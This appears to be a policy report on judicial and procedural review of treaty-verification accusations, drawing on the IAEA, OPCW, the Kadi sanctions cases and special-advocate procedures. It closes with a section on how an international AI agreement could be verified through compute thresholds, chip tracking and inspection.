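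Environmental law offers a precedent for protecting an accuser's name without hiding the accusation. Under the Aarhus Convention, a treaty on public rights in environmental matters, any member of the public can complain that a country has broken the rules. A committee of nine experts, who serve in a personal capacity, examines the complaints. The public had brought 183 cases by 2021, according to Revill and colleagues. The committee rejects anonymous complaints, but it can keep a complainant's identity confidential if the person fears retaliation. The accused government still sees the substance of the complaint and can respond. Revill and colleagues expect that public complaints about weapons treaties would be highly contentious. A weapons inspectorate would also face cases where the details of an accusation reveal its source, although many tips concern a purchase or a building that several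 people could have noticed.

### The right of reply

A state can answer an accusation only if it knows roughly what it is accused of and has time to respond. According to Russia in Global Affairs, when IAEA Director General Rafael Grossi sought access to sites in Iran in 2020, his reports did not directly mention the archive Israel had taken. Iran could guess that the requests were connected to the archive, but it had no official account of that connection to answer.

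The test-ban treaty sets strict deadlines for replies. A state questioned directly by another party must reply within 48 hours. If the question goes through the Executive Council, the Council has 24 hours to forward it, the accused state has 48 hours to respond, and the Council has another 24 hours to return the answer, for a total of 96 hours. A party that still isn't satisfied can ask for a special meeting of the Council. A party can also request an inspection straight away, without waiting for an answer.

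Speed matters under that treaty because the evidence disappears. Xenon-133, one of the gases that can reveal a nuclear explosion, has a half-life of about 5.2 days, so only about 59% of it remains after 96 hours. A state that must search old military files needs longer, and can be given more time because documents do not decay. The IAEA allowed Iran several months in 2015. According to the IAEA, Iran explained in writing, the Agency asked about whatever remained unclear, and technical experts met before a final meeting.

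An open inspectorate could combine these practices. It would send the accused state a draft with the evidence the state is allowed to see, invite corrections and publish the state's reply alongside the final report. It would also explain which of the state's points had changed the analysis and why it had rejected the others. The OPCW gave this kind of explanation much better for Syria's theories about Douma in 2023 than for its own inspectors' doubts in 2019. The deadline would depend on how quickly the evidence could disappear. If the state did not reply, the inspectors would finish the report and record the lack of a reply, but they would not treat it as a confession. A government may refuse to answer because it is guilty, because it rejects the inspectorate's authority, or because the answer would reveal an unrelated military secret.

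## Review by courts and tribunals

A state that has answered every allegation and still loses the vote has almost no way to have an independent court check the decision. Existing tribunals can interpret the treaties, protect an inspectorate's employees and examine sanctions on individuals and companies, but none can decide whether the IAEA's Board, or any similar body, had enough evidence to find a state in violation.

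### Arbitration and its exception

Paragraph 22 of the IAEA's model safeguards agreement, INFCIRC/153, lets either the Agency or a state demand arbitration if they disagree about what their agreement means or how it applies and negotiation fails. Each side appoints one arbitrator, and those two choose a third as chairman. If a seat is still empty after 30 days, either side can ask the President of the International Court of Justice to fill it, so neither can block the case by refusing to take part. The tribunal's decisions are binding and need two of the three votes, so the chairman decides the case if each of the other arbitrators supports the side that appointed them.

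However, the paragraph excludes any dispute over "a finding by the Board under paragraph 19" or over action the Board takes because of such a finding. This is the "not able to verify" finding that the Board made against Iran, and it is the most important accusation a state might want to challenge. A state can take almost any other dispute to arbitration.

Governments deliberately excluded disputes about possible diversion from arbitration. Fisher and Mayhew (2023), in *Safeguards Non-Compliance and the Utility of Arbitration under Safeguards Agreements*, recount that negotiators debated whether to allow them, and that governments accepted the IAEA Secretariat's proposal to leave them out because they did not want to weaken the Agency's own power to judge non-compliance. When Fisher and Mayhew wrote, nobody had ever used the arbitration clause. The Board had by then reported six states to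 the Security Council, and none of those cases could have gone to arbitration.

The remaining disputes still matter. Fisher and Mayhew suggest that arbitration might suit a case in which a state obstructs inspectors for a long time without any sign of diversion. In 2020, Iran argued that tips from intelligence services gave the Agency no right to ask for access, which was also largely a question of interpretation. Arbitrators could have answered it without deciding whether Iran had hidden any uranium, and other states would have learned when a tip can justify a request. Arbitrators could also have ruled on Iran's claim in 2025 that it could suspend cooperation, although lawyers might disagree about whether the Board's finding in June of that year had already put the matter beyond arbitration.

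Both the Agency and states have reasons to avoid arbitration. If the Agency lost, its credibility would suffer and other states might be encouraged to bring weak claims. Fisher and Mayhew would keep the arbitration clause but try diplomacy first. They also warn that a procedure can weaken from lack of use, as special inspections have since North Korea refused one in 1993. Revill and colleagues see a similar pattern in other weapons treaties, where governments have mostly preferred political settlements to the arbitration available to them.

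The Permanent Court of Arbitration's *The PCA and Disputes involving International Organizations* (2025) describes existing rules for disputes between states and international organisations, so a lack of procedures is not the obstacle to review. Under these rules, arbitrators apply the organisation's own rules, the agreement between the parties and, where appropriate, general international law.

### The International Court of Justice

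Article XVII of the IAEA Statute sends any unsettled dispute about the Statute to the International Court of Justice (ICJ), unless the parties agree on another method. Only states can be parties to ICJ cases, so an accused state cannot sue the Agency. It would have to sue another government, perhaps one that had voted for the finding against it, and convince the judges that the two of them had a dispute about the Statute. No state appears to have tried this over a safeguards finding.

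Under Article XIV of the Chemical Weapons Convention, states can take a dispute to the ICJ only by mutual consent, which an accuser with a weak case is unlikely to give. The governing bodies of the IAEA and the OPCW can ask the Court for an advisory opinion if the UN General Assembly authorises it. Such an opinion isn't binding, and to get one the accused state would need the support of a governing body that may just have voted against it.

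Governments have accepted more review in civil aviation than in weapons treaties. Under the 1944 Chicago Convention, the 36-member Council of the International Civil Aviation Organization decides certain disputes between members, and the loser can appeal to the International Court of Justice. In May 2025 the Council found that Russia had broken the convention over the destruction of Malaysia Airlines flight MH17, which a missile brought down over Ukraine in 2014. Russia denied responsibility and appealed that September. Australia and the Netherlands had openly brought the case, so it differs from one in which a Board acts on its own staff's report. Still, a council of governments ruled on a very serious accusation and its decision could be appealed, a combination that weapons treaties lack.

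### Immunity in national courts

National courts mostly cannot hear claims against international organisations because these organisations have immunity. INFCIRC/153 requires each state to grant the IAEA and its staff the immunities they need to do their work. This is sensible, because if a court in Vienna could order the IAEA to withdraw a report, a court in the accused country could claim the same power.

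The European Court of Human Rights has accepted such immunities, though in *Waite and Kennedy v. Germany* (1999) it gave weight to the fact that the claimants had another reasonable way to pursue their rights. In 2013 it let the UN keep its immunity against relatives of people murdered at Srebrenica, who had no such alternative. A national court might therefore refuse to hear a state or company that an inspectorate has wrongly accused, even if no other court would hear it.

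Employees usually cannot sue an international organisation in national courts, so most organisations accept a special tribunal for staff disputes. The OPCW uses the Administrative Tribunal of the International Labour Organization (ILO). In 2003 the tribunal had to decide whether governments could dismiss the OPCW's head because they had lost confidence in him.

### Bustani and the independence of inspectors

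José Bustani, a Brazilian diplomat, was the first Director-General of the OPCW. In May 2000, a year early, the member states reappointed him by acclamation to a second term ending in May 2005. In March 2002 the United States asked the Executive Council to call for his resignation. The vote was 17 to 5 in favour, with 18 abstentions, but the motion fell well short of the two-thirds of all members it needed. The United States then requested a special session of the conference of all member states, which dismissed him on 22 April by 48 votes to 7, with 43 abstentions.

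American officials accused Bustani of managing finances poorly, lacking transparency and damaging staff morale. He answered the charges and argued that the conference had given in to political pressure, including an American threat to withhold money. He has since said that the United States wanted him out because he was trying to bring Iraq into the Chemical Weapons Convention, which would have meant inspections there.

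The OPCW argued that the ILO Administrative Tribunal could not hear the case, because the Director-General was not a member of staff and his dismissal was a political decision by the organisation's highest body. The Tribunal rejected both arguments in *Judgment No. 2232*. It held that ending an international official's contract early is an administrative decision "even if it is based on political considerations", and that such a decision can be reviewed however senior the body that made it.

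The Tribunal also found the conference's reasons "extremely vague". It reasoned that letting governments remove the head of an organisation at will would expose its officials to pressure and political change. Governments might be able to dismiss a head for grave misconduct, but only after he had defended himself before an independent and impartial body. Bustani had had no such chance, so the Tribunal set aside his dismissal.

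He did not ask for his job back. He asked for €1 million in moral damages, which he intended to give to the OPCW's work in developing countries. The Tribunal awarded him €50,000 in moral damages, the salary he would have earned until May 2005, and €5,000 in costs.

The ruling set a useful precedent for inspectors, since a Director-General who fears dismissal is less likely to report findings that a major contributor would dislike. But it is a weak deterrent, because it came almost fifteen months after the dismissal, when Bustani's successor was already in place, and the OPCW rather than the United States had to pay the three years' salary. A powerful government could still consider it worthwhile to replace a director with a more compliant one.

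*Casenote*, a commentary on the ruling, suggests that the judgment may be the beginning of judicial review of political bodies, but cautions that the head of an organisation is also an employee. The Tribunal had jurisdiction because of the employment contract, so it could not have heard a complaint from Syria or Iraq about an inspection report.

A later OPCW case shows how easily people confuse a ruling on procedure with a ruling on the facts. In 2020 the organisation censured Brendan Whelan, one of the inspectors who disputed its account of the Douma attack, for breaching confidentiality. Whelan complained to the Tribunal that the disciplinary procedure was unfair. He won €20,000, after first seeking €350,000, in a judgment that attracted notice only in April 2026. Some commentators said the ruling showed he had been right about Douma. Al-Bab's *Deniers of chemical attacks in Syria claim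 employment tribunal’s ruling proves them* (2026) points out that the case concerned disciplinary procedure, not the truth of his claims. The blog has long criticised Whelan, but it is right on this point.

### Kadi: sanctions based on secret evidence

Counter-terrorism provides the closest working model for reviewing an accusation based on intelligence. Security Council resolutions required all states to freeze the funds of people associated with Osama bin Laden, al-Qaeda or the Taliban, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *The Court dismisses the appeals against the General Court’s ‘Kadi II’ judgment* (2013). A government would propose a name to the Council's sanctions committee with a statement of its case, much of which it could keep confidential. Chesterman noted in 2006 that intelligence had begun to affect the rights of named individuals who learned little about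 why a government had chosen them.

Yassin Kadi, a Saudi businessman, went onto the UN Security Council's sanctions list on 17 October 2001, five days after the US Treasury had designated him a terrorist. The EU put the listing into effect through its own regulation. Kadi challenged that regulation in the EU's courts, which can annul EU law but have no power over the Security Council.

#### The 2008 judgment on reasons

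A lower EU court dismissed Kadi's claim in 2005, largely because it thought it could not indirectly review a Security Council decision. The Court of Justice disagreed on 3 September 2008, holding that EU courts must ensure "in principle the full review" of EU measures for respect of fundamental rights, even when those measures carry out a Security Council resolution. Nobody had told Kadi the reasons for his listing, so he could not defend himself and the judges could not tell whether the listing was justified. The Court annulled the regulation as far as it concerned him but left it in force for up to three months so that the EU could correct the procedure.

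The European Commission then obtained a summary of reasons from the UN committee, sent it to Kadi, considered his comments and listed him again in November 2008.

#### The 2013 judgment on evidence

Kadi sued again, this time because he had been given reasons for his listing but no evidence. The Commission, the Council of the EU and Britain wanted the courts to step in only if a listing was manifestly wrong. They also pointed out that the EU did not have the evidence, which was in a confidential file that a UN member had given to the sanctions committee. Kadi replied that the Commission had not even asked for it. The Court of Justice of the European Union accepted that UN rules did not oblige the committee to hand over anything beyond the summary of reasons.

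Even so, it ruled for Kadi on 18 July 2013. Its test has several steps:

1. The authority must give the person the reasons and an opportunity to respond, and must examine the response carefully.
2. The court checks whether each reason is specific enough to answer.
3. The court checks whether the reason has a "solid factual basis". The authority has to support the allegation, and the person does not have to prove it false.
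4. If the authority says that evidence is too sensitive to disclose, the judges can look at it themselves and decide whether secrecy is justified. If it is, they may accept a summary, but they must consider whether the evidence deserves less weight because the person could not answer it.
5. If at least one reason is sufficiently specific, well supported and serious enough to justify the listing, the listing stands.

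European Sanctions' *The ECJ's judgment in Kadi II* (2013) stresses that the court relies only on material disclosed to it and disregards any reason that this material does not support. An authority can withhold secret evidence from the judges, but it cannot then rely on that evidence in its case.

One allegation was that Kadi had owned companies in Albania that passed money to extremists. The Court found this too vague to answer because the allegation did not identify the companies, the extremists or the dates. The other allegations were specific enough, but Kadi had responded to them and the EU had no evidence to rebut his answers.

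| Date | Event | Years since the UN listing |
|---|---|---|
| October 2001 | The UN committee lists Kadi | 0 |
| September 2005 | A lower EU court dismisses his claim | 3.9 |
| September 2008 | The Court of Justice requires reasons | 6.9 |
| September 2010 | The lower court annuls the second EU listing | 9.0 |
| October 2012 | The UN committee removes his name | 11.0 |
| July 2013 | The Court of Justice requires evidence | 11.7 |

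Kadi spent eleven years on the UN list. FDD's *Europe’s Top Court Rejects Sanctions Against Saudi Businessman* (2013) notes that the UN had lifted its restrictions before the final judgment, so his last victory had little practical effect for him.

EU courts soon applied the same approach to sanctions over nuclear weapons. In 2010 the EU froze the assets of Fulmen, an Iranian electrical company, alleging that it had installed equipment at the Fordow enrichment plant before the plant's existence was public. The EU's governments had information from one member state but would not give the judges any evidence, or even a summary of it. In November 2013 the Court of Justice upheld the annulment of the listing. The judges could not accept the allegation simply because a government had made it, though they did not find that it was false.

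### The UN Ombudsperson

The Security Council had its own reason to improve the procedure: European states could not obey both the sanctions committee and their courts if the two disagreed. According to Diritti Comparati's *Kadi II, or the happy ending of K’s trial*, the Council created a "focal point" in 2006, an office that received requests for removal from the list. In December 2009, fifteen months after the first Kadi judgment, it added an independent Ombudsperson for people on the al-Qaeda list.

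The Ombudsperson gathers information from governments for about four months, discusses the case with the petitioner and others for another two, and then sends the committee a report with a recommendation. Since 2011, a recommendation to remove a name takes effect 60 days after the committee finishes considering it, unless the committee decides by consensus to keep the name. Before then, a single member could keep someone on the list. The whole procedure takes roughly nine months without extensions and about thirteen with the available extensions.

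A single committee member can still refer a case to the full Security Council, where the five permanent members have vetoes. The Court of Justice of the European Union recorded other objections from Kadi's lawyers: petitioners do not see the evidence and have no right to address the committee, and the Ombudsperson cannot force a government to share its files. Even an impartial Ombudsperson may therefore review only the evidence that the accusing government chose to provide.

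The UN Office of the Ombudsperson (2024) had accepted 111 petitions by 26 September 2024, or about eight a year. Earlier that year, it counted 106 completed cases, 103 of which had produced a full report to the committee. The caseload is small, but the procedure still works. The UN Security Council's *Security Council ISIL (Da’esh) and Al-Qaida Sanctions Committee Removes One Entry* (2025) announced a removal on 9 June 2025 after an Ombudsperson's report. However, people listed for helping North Korea's weapons programmes cannot use this procedure and have to go through the focal point, which has weaker powers.

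An ombudsperson is an attractive way to review an inspectorate because governments need not accept a court. The ombudsperson only makes a recommendation, but governments have to act together to reject it.

### Closed hearings and special advocates

A court that examines secret evidence must decide what the accused may know. In a closed material procedure, the judge sees evidence that the affected party does not. Britain introduced special advocates for such hearings in 1997, after the European Court of Human Rights ruled in *Chahal v. United Kingdom* (1996) that a man facing deportation had no effective way to challenge the secret case against him.

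A special advocate is a security-cleared lawyer who represents the interests of a person excluded from a closed hearing. The advocate talks to the person and the person's own lawyers before reading the secret file. After that, the advocate needs permission to discuss the case with them. In the closed hearing, the advocate argues that the government should disclose more of the file and challenges whatever remains secret. The court may then issue two judgments, one public and one closed.

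Most of Britain's special advocates told the government in 2011 that the procedure for secret evidence was inherently unfair. They could cross-examine a witness but could not ask the excluded party, the one person who might know why the witness was wrong, and they could rarely call experts of their own. In *Al Rawi v. Security Service* the same year, Lord Kerr warned that "evidence which has been insulated from challenge may positively mislead". One example is the account of mobile weapons laboratories in Iraq that the informant known as Curveball invented.

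Courts have set a minimum level of disclosure. After a ruling from the European Court of Human Rights in 2009, Britain's highest court held that a terrorist suspect under a control order must learn enough about the allegations to give effective instructions to the special advocate. If the government will not disclose that much, it cannot rely on the allegation. Parliament nevertheless extended closed procedures to most civil cases in 2013. Supporters argued that without these procedures the government had to settle claims it could have won, because its defence was secret.

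In 2013 Britain's Supreme Court ruled in favour of Bank Mellat, an Iranian bank that the Treasury had cut off from the British financial market because of its alleged role in financing Iran's nuclear and missile programmes. The government had insisted that the judges read a secret judgment from a lower court. They held their first closed hearing to do so, and found nothing in the judgment that could have affected their reasoning. Governments may sincerely believe a secret document is essential when it isn't, and nobody can find out unless a judge reads it.

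A weapons tribunal would need to change this model. No state would trust an advocate vetted by its accuser, so the treaty's members could agree on a list of advocates in advance and let the accused state choose from it. The advocate would also need a technical adviser. Even then, some secrets would be easier to summarize safely than others. If the charge is that a building contains a steel chamber for explosions, a one-sentence summary lets the state's engineers explain the building, but any useful summary of what one official told another in a private meeting might identify the informant.

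### What courts require of intelligence sharing

A few courts have examined intelligence sharing between countries, nearly always in response to privacy complaints. After Edward Snowden's disclosures in 2013, Liberty and other rights groups challenged Britain's use of communications that the US National Security Agency had intercepted. They brought the case to the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, which hears complaints against the British intelligence services.

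During the case, the government disclosed a short description of its previously secret rules for requesting and handling this material. The Tribunal decided in December 2014 that the arrangements were now lawful because people could know of these rules. On 6 February 2015, it ruled in *Liberty v. GCHQ* that they had been unlawful before the disclosure, its first ruling against an intelligence agency in its fifteen years. The disclosure exposed no sources, so an inspectorate could surely publish its own rules on receiving intelligence, though critics could fairly object that the government had cured years of illegality with a few paragraphs.

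In *Big Brother Watch v. United Kingdom* (2021), the European Court of Human Rights set conditions for states that ask foreign services for intercepted communications. A state's law must set out clearly when it may make such requests and must prevent it from using an ally to get round its own limits. The state also needs independent supervision and safeguards for storing, using, passing on and destroying the material. The court found, by 12 votes to 5, that Britain's rules on receiving such material met this standard, but it ruled against Britain's bulk interception regime. In *Centrum för rättvisa v. Sweden*, decided the same day, it objected that Swedish law did not require officials to consider people's privacy before sending material to foreign partners.

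In May 2020, Germany's Constitutional Court addressed originator control in a case that foreign journalists had brought against the surveillance powers of the BND, Germany's foreign intelligence service. The court ruled that the third-party rule must not prevent independent overseers from checking the BND's cooperation with other services, and that Germany should arrange its agreements with those services accordingly. The overseers must keep the same secrets, but they should not count as a "third party".

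This is probably the most useful idea in these cases for an inspectorate. A government that gives the IAEA a document on condition that it goes no further could accept from the start that the reviewing judges count as part of the recipient. The judges would then not need to ask the government's permission during a dispute, when it might dislike where the case was heading.

None of these rulings helps an accused state directly, because the courts were protecting people whose messages the services had read, and a state has no human right to privacy. The judges also didn't ask whether the intelligence was true, so an agency could follow every rule in *Big Brother Watch* and still pass on a forged letter.

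### What a court could review

A treaty could give judges any of four jobs, which differ greatly in how much power governments would have to give up.

| What judges examine | Question | When | Who might bring the case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mandate | Did the inspectorate and governing body stay within their powers? | At any stage | The accused state or the inspectorate |
| Procedure | Did the state learn the case against it and have a real chance to reply? | After a finding | The accused state |
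| Evidence | Does the file contain enough reliable evidence for the finding? | After a finding | The accused state, or the accuser if the body dismissed the case |
| Verdict | Did the state break the treaty? | In place of the governing body's decision | The accuser |

Review of the mandate would change the least. Arbitrators can already interpret safeguards agreements, and extending this to the Board's legal powers would settle questions such as whether the Board must report non-compliance to the Security Council or can choose whether to do so. Procedural review would add the test from the 2008 Kadi judgment, under which the state must be told the case against it and given a chance to respond. This test is easy to meet, and a governing body could pass it by sending the state detailed reasons and then ignoring its reply.

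Review of the evidence would apply the 2013 test to states. Judges would ask whether the Board had at least one sufficient reason that the file supported, leaving out any evidence the supplier would not let them see. If not, the Board would have to reconsider. Having judges decide for themselves whether Iran had a weapons programme would be stronger still, but it would take the decision away from the Board altogether, and governments that would not let arbitrators review the Board's findings are very unlikely to accept that.

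Some assumed numbers show what evidence review could achieve. Suppose a governing body makes 100 findings, of which ten are wrong. The court overturns six of the ten wrong findings, and mistakenly overturns 5% of the 90 correct ones:

findings that survive: 4 wrong + 85.5 correct = 89.5
findings overturned: 6 wrong + 4.5 correct = 10.5

Among findings the court has not annulled, the share that are wrong falls from 10% to about 4.5%, which would give sceptical governments more reason to believe those findings. But about 43% of the states that won in court would have broken the treaty, so an annulment should not count as proof of innocence. The court could make this clearer by sending a weak finding back to the inspectors instead of annulling it.

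If only the accused can bring a case, the court can correct false accusations but not a decision to ignore a real violation. Allowing a group of members, perhaps a fifth of the Board, to challenge such a decision would make the system more balanced. But it would also let a persistent minority tie up the inspectorate in litigation, so the court would need the power to reject weak cases early. Companies named in a report are in a different position because some can already challenge penalties in court, including EU fines on AI developers.

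Given this comparison, a treaty should probably let courts or tribunals review mandate, procedure and evidence, but leave the verdict to the governing body. That would go far beyond anything now in force.

### Objections

#### States will not consent

Governments rejected arbitration of diversion findings when they negotiated INFCIRC/153, and they have not become more willing to accept international courts since. Even when a treaty creates a court, its members can later stop it from working. The World Trade Organization had the most active court for disputes between governments, but the United States blocked the appointment of new appeal judges until the appeals body stopped working in December 2019.

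Still, a state that opts out of review gives up a means of defending itself, whereas keeping inspectors out protects its secrets. An optional protocol could therefore work even if the states most likely to cheat never joined. The main resistance would come from governments that expect to win votes on the governing body and see no reason to let judges overturn the results. They might accept review in return for something they want, such as wider access for inspectors. In Europe, lower courts refused to examine the basis for Security Council listings until the Court of Justice did so, and the Security Council responded by improving its procedure, but no court has comparable leverage over the IAEA's Board.

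#### Judges lack expertise

Judges can catch many errors in this field without knowing physics. A judge could have noticed that one of the Niger letters was signed by a minister who had left office long before, or that Curveball's reports all came from one source. Other errors require specialists to detect. Few judges can tell whether a uranium particle came from an enrichment plant, and to assess the green salt drawings, a court would have to appoint its own chemists, as the ICJ has sometimes appointed experts in cases about rivers, coasts and war damage.

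Judges could also defer to inspectors on measurements but review their reasoning more strictly. For example, they would accept a laboratory's isotope ratio but ask whether the report had considered other explanations for it. This distinction would be hard to maintain in a case like Parchin, where the dispute was almost entirely technical.

#### Review is too slow

Kadi's eleven-year delay would be far too long in a nuclear crisis, but most of it came from two rounds of litigation through two levels of court, with a new EU listing in between. The International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea decides urgent applications to release detained ships much faster. Its rules call for a hearing within 15 days and a judgment within 14 days after the hearing ends. Evidence about a weapons programme is more complicated, but a treaty could require a decision within six or nine months.

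The governing body does not have to wait for a review to finish before it acts. The IAEA's Board can already demand urgent action during arbitration, and a finding could likewise remain in force during review. A nine-month review of the Board's June 2025 finding against Iran would have ended about half a year before the Board reported the case to the Security Council. The review would not have protected Iran from attack, which no court can guarantee.

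#### Suppliers will withhold evidence

The objection that court review could expose secret intelligence has the most history behind it. In January 1985, the United States withdrew from the case Nicaragua had brought against it at the International Court of Justice over its support for rebels. One reason it gave was that much of its evidence was sensitive intelligence, which it would not present in public or before a court with two judges from Warsaw Pact countries. In Britain, the Court of Appeal in 2010 published seven paragraphs about the American treatment of Binyam Mohamed, a former Guantánamo prisoner, over the British government's objections. Ministers later claimed that the United States had become more cautious about sharing intelligence, and used this to argue for wider use of closed court procedures.

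Ripley's *Standards of Admissibility for U.S. Intelligence as Evidence in International Criminal Proceedings* shows that the tribunal for the former Yugoslavia shaped its rules to encourage the United States to disclose intelligence, and that later tribunals copied or adapted those rules. Prosecutors must disclose evidence that might help the defence, which gives intelligence services another reason to hesitate before sharing information with them.

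Yet accommodating rules did not guarantee cooperation. David Crane, the first chief prosecutor at the Special Court for Sierra Leone and a former lawyer for the US Defense Intelligence Agency, told Ripley that the Americans still gave him nothing, "because it was not in the interest of the US". If governments decide whether to share intelligence mainly on political grounds, an inspectorate that avoids review to please them may receive less than it expects.

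Courts can sometimes gain access to secret evidence by refusing to proceed without it. In June 2008 judges at the International Criminal Court halted the trial of Thomas Lubanga, a Congolese militia leader, because prosecutors had accepted more than 200 documents, mostly from the UN, on condition of secrecy and could not show the defence those that might help it. By November the suppliers had agreed to let the judges see all the documents, and the trial went ahead. But the UN is easier to persuade than an intelligence agency, and it had an interest in the trial's success.

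Review could also make suppliers more willing to share intelligence. In the earlier example based on Carnegie and Carson's argument, a supplier would tolerate a 10% chance of a leak if the inspectorate's word carried half the weight of the evidence itself. If review by respected judges raised that weight to 70%, and nothing else changed, the supplier would tolerate a 14% chance. Review would therefore encourage sharing as long as the judges and their staff added less than four percentage points to the risk. Three judges in a secure reading room might stay below that limit, but a court of fifteen with clerks, translators and a judge from the accused state probably would not.

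## Who would verify an AI agreement

No inspectorate for AI exists yet, so governments could still write its rules on intelligence, disclosure and judicial review before the first accusation. So far they have agreed only to talk, and the detailed proposals come from researchers.

### What governments have agreed

The United States and China held their first high-level talks on the dangers of AI in Woodside, California, in 2023. A follow-up meeting in Switzerland the next year went badly. People who attended told the Los Angeles Times that the Chinese delegation treated American worries about runaway AI as academic and turned the conversation to export controls (*Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk*, 2026). Jake Sullivan, the US national security adviser at the time, thought Beijing naturally regarded any American proposal to limit a technology as a trap. The two countries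 agreed in November 2024 to keep AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons, but they set up no way to check compliance.

Interest revived in 2026, when the ability of Anthropic's Mythos model to break into computer systems alarmed both governments. AI talks were one of the main results of the Beijing summit that May. Beijing announced the talks formally, but Washington at first issued no parallel statement, according to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*.

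The American and Chinese governments published statements after President Xi's visit to Washington in September. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both texts, which describe a dialogue on risks and benefits and a communication channel for AI incidents. They differ mainly in what they call the technology, because President Trump prefers "super intelligence" to "artificial intelligence". China's text kept "AI", though its foreign ministry said it respected the American wording, according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*. The announced terms include no inspections, declarations or other verification.

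The incident channel may still be useful. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, told VOA (*US, China plan AI incident channel*) that one likely reason for a warning would be an AI agent, a program that acts on its own, gaining unauthorised access to websites in either country. Both governments would first need to make their own companies report serious incidents, and then agree on how serious an incident must be before they warn each other. But neither government would be able to check whether the other was keeping its promise to give warnings.

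US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that he also expected the two sides to exchange practices for testing advanced models before release, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). The next round of talks was due that month. By 17 November it had not taken place, and public statements did not explain who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert, as EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) pointed out. Neither government appears to have since announced that the round took place.

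On 21 September, as leaders gathered for the UN General Assembly, more than 20 of them, including those of Finland, Norway and the European Union, called for binding safety measures. They proposed mandatory testing, shared incident reports and possibly a UN-backed institution that could enable verification, according to Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026). The call is not binding and creates no agency. The Jakarta Post's *Leaders push for global AI safeguards as UN week opens* (2026) reports that the first signatories did not include the United States, China, Britain, France, Japan or India. The United States and China, whose data centres matter most, have therefore not endorsed the idea.

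### What inspectors could check

Nobody can reliably predict what an AI model will be able to do before training it, so most proposals set a compute threshold, which is a limit on the total number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used in training. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and require approval for runs above 10²². They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants governments to halt the development of AI that far surpasses people. Their limits are accordingly strict, and the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 already exceeded the proposed maximum, taking about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train.

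Training on this scale needs large numbers of specialised chips. Under the MIRI draft, nobody could keep a cluster more powerful than 16 H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip, outside a monitored facility. An H100 can perform about 989 trillion operations a second. If 16 of them ran without a break at half that speed, the time they would need to reach the ban is:

10²⁴ ÷ (16 × 989 × 10¹² × 0.5) ≈ 126 million seconds, or about four years

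Anyone trying to cheat quickly would need hundreds or thousands of chips, and the power and cooling to run them. Satellites can detect some of that equipment, but not what the chips are computing.

| Question | Method | Access |
|---|---|---|
| Is there a large data centre here? | Satellite and thermal images, power use, trade records | None |
| Where do new chips go? | Monitoring of factories, sales and shipments | Factories and company records |
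| How many chips does a data centre hold? | Counting them and installing cameras | The building |
| Did the chips do the work that the operator declared? | Running part of the work again and comparing results | Code and data, in a computing centre both sides trust |
| Are the chips doing something else? | Devices that measure power or record traffic between chips | Space beside the chips |
| Is there a hidden project? | Informants, intercepts and hacking | None by consent, though much of this is espionage |

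National technical means can therefore answer the first question in the table and help with the second and the last. For the middle questions, which involve telling a permitted job from a forbidden one, inspectors would depend almost entirely on access.

Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, prefer tracking chips from the factory to searching for secret data centres. Only a few companies can make advanced chips, while secret data centres may be hard to spot, and a single training run could be split across several small ones. Inspectors could begin counting chips immediately. Servers at known places might also check a chip's location by timing its replies, since the delay limits how far away it can be, but anyone who extracted the chip's secret key could fake the replies. Most of the other methods need years of development. Power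 readings alone probably won't distinguish one kind of work from another if a government is trying to disguise it.

Inspectors at a declared data centre could keep accounts much as the IAEA does for plutonium. They know how many hours of chip time were available and subtract the hours they have verified:

unexplained chip-hours = chip-hours available − chip-hours verified

Suppose a data centre has 10,000 H100s and inspectors verify 95% of their work over 30 days. The remaining 5% is equivalent to 500 chips running all month. At half their peak speed, those chips could perform about 6.4 × 10²³ operations, nearly two-thirds of the amount needed to break the ban. In a centre ten times as large, the same 5% would be enough for six forbidden runs. The IAEA has a similar difficulty at big plutonium plants, although chips are easier to count than plutonium powder.

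#### Six layers

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) proposes six methods that could each provide separate evidence of compliance: security features inside the chips, devices that read the traffic between chips, sensors that measure quantities such as power, whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. The chip features and traffic-reading devices offer the closest view of what a data centre is doing, but a determined state could probably get round them until engineers solve a long list of problems. Whistleblower programmes, interviews and intelligence could begin with little preparation.

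The chance of catching a violation depends heavily on whether the layers fail independently. If they do, and each has a 40% chance of catching a violation, all six together would catch about 95% of violations, and the three that rely on people would catch about 78%. But a state could defeat all three of those in the same way, by giving the work to a small group of loyal engineers and watching them closely. The three together might then catch little more than the 40% that one would catch alone. These numbers are only illustrative. For the next few years, though, an AI agreement would have to rely heavily on methods with this weakness.

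Baker and colleagues also note that national intelligence is more adversarial than the other layers and harder for third parties to check. But a government could use it without anyone's permission, so it would be available on the first day of an agreement.

Limits on research would increase this reliance on people. The MIRI draft also bans work on more efficient training methods, which doesn't require a large building or many chips. Its enforcers would interview researchers, monitor where they work and place auditors in high-risk organisations. Scher and colleagues think this is feasible because they estimate that the leading AI companies have around 5,000 technical staff. They concede that a handful of people using ordinary computers to work on a different approach to AI might escape notice.

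### A coalition run from Washington and Beijing

Scher and colleagues wrote their proposal as a full draft treaty that specifies who would do each job. The United States and China would lead a coalition open to other states and would initially be the only members of its Executive Council. A Coalition Technical Body, led by a Director-General, would coordinate the checks. The Council would appoint the Director-General for four years and could dismiss them, but it acts by consensus, so neither government could do this alone. The Director-General would therefore be better protected than José Bustani was at the OPCW, although either government could still refuse to renew one who had displeased it.

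#### Where the information would come from

Article X describes the parties' own information gathering, expressly including that of their intelligence services, as "a key source of information for the coalition". The Technical Body would receive this information and set standards for collecting it. Scher and colleagues thought the body did not need a large intelligence operation of its own, because they expect states to watch each other closely anyway. Whistleblowers would be the other key source, and they would be protected from retaliation and have a right to asylum.

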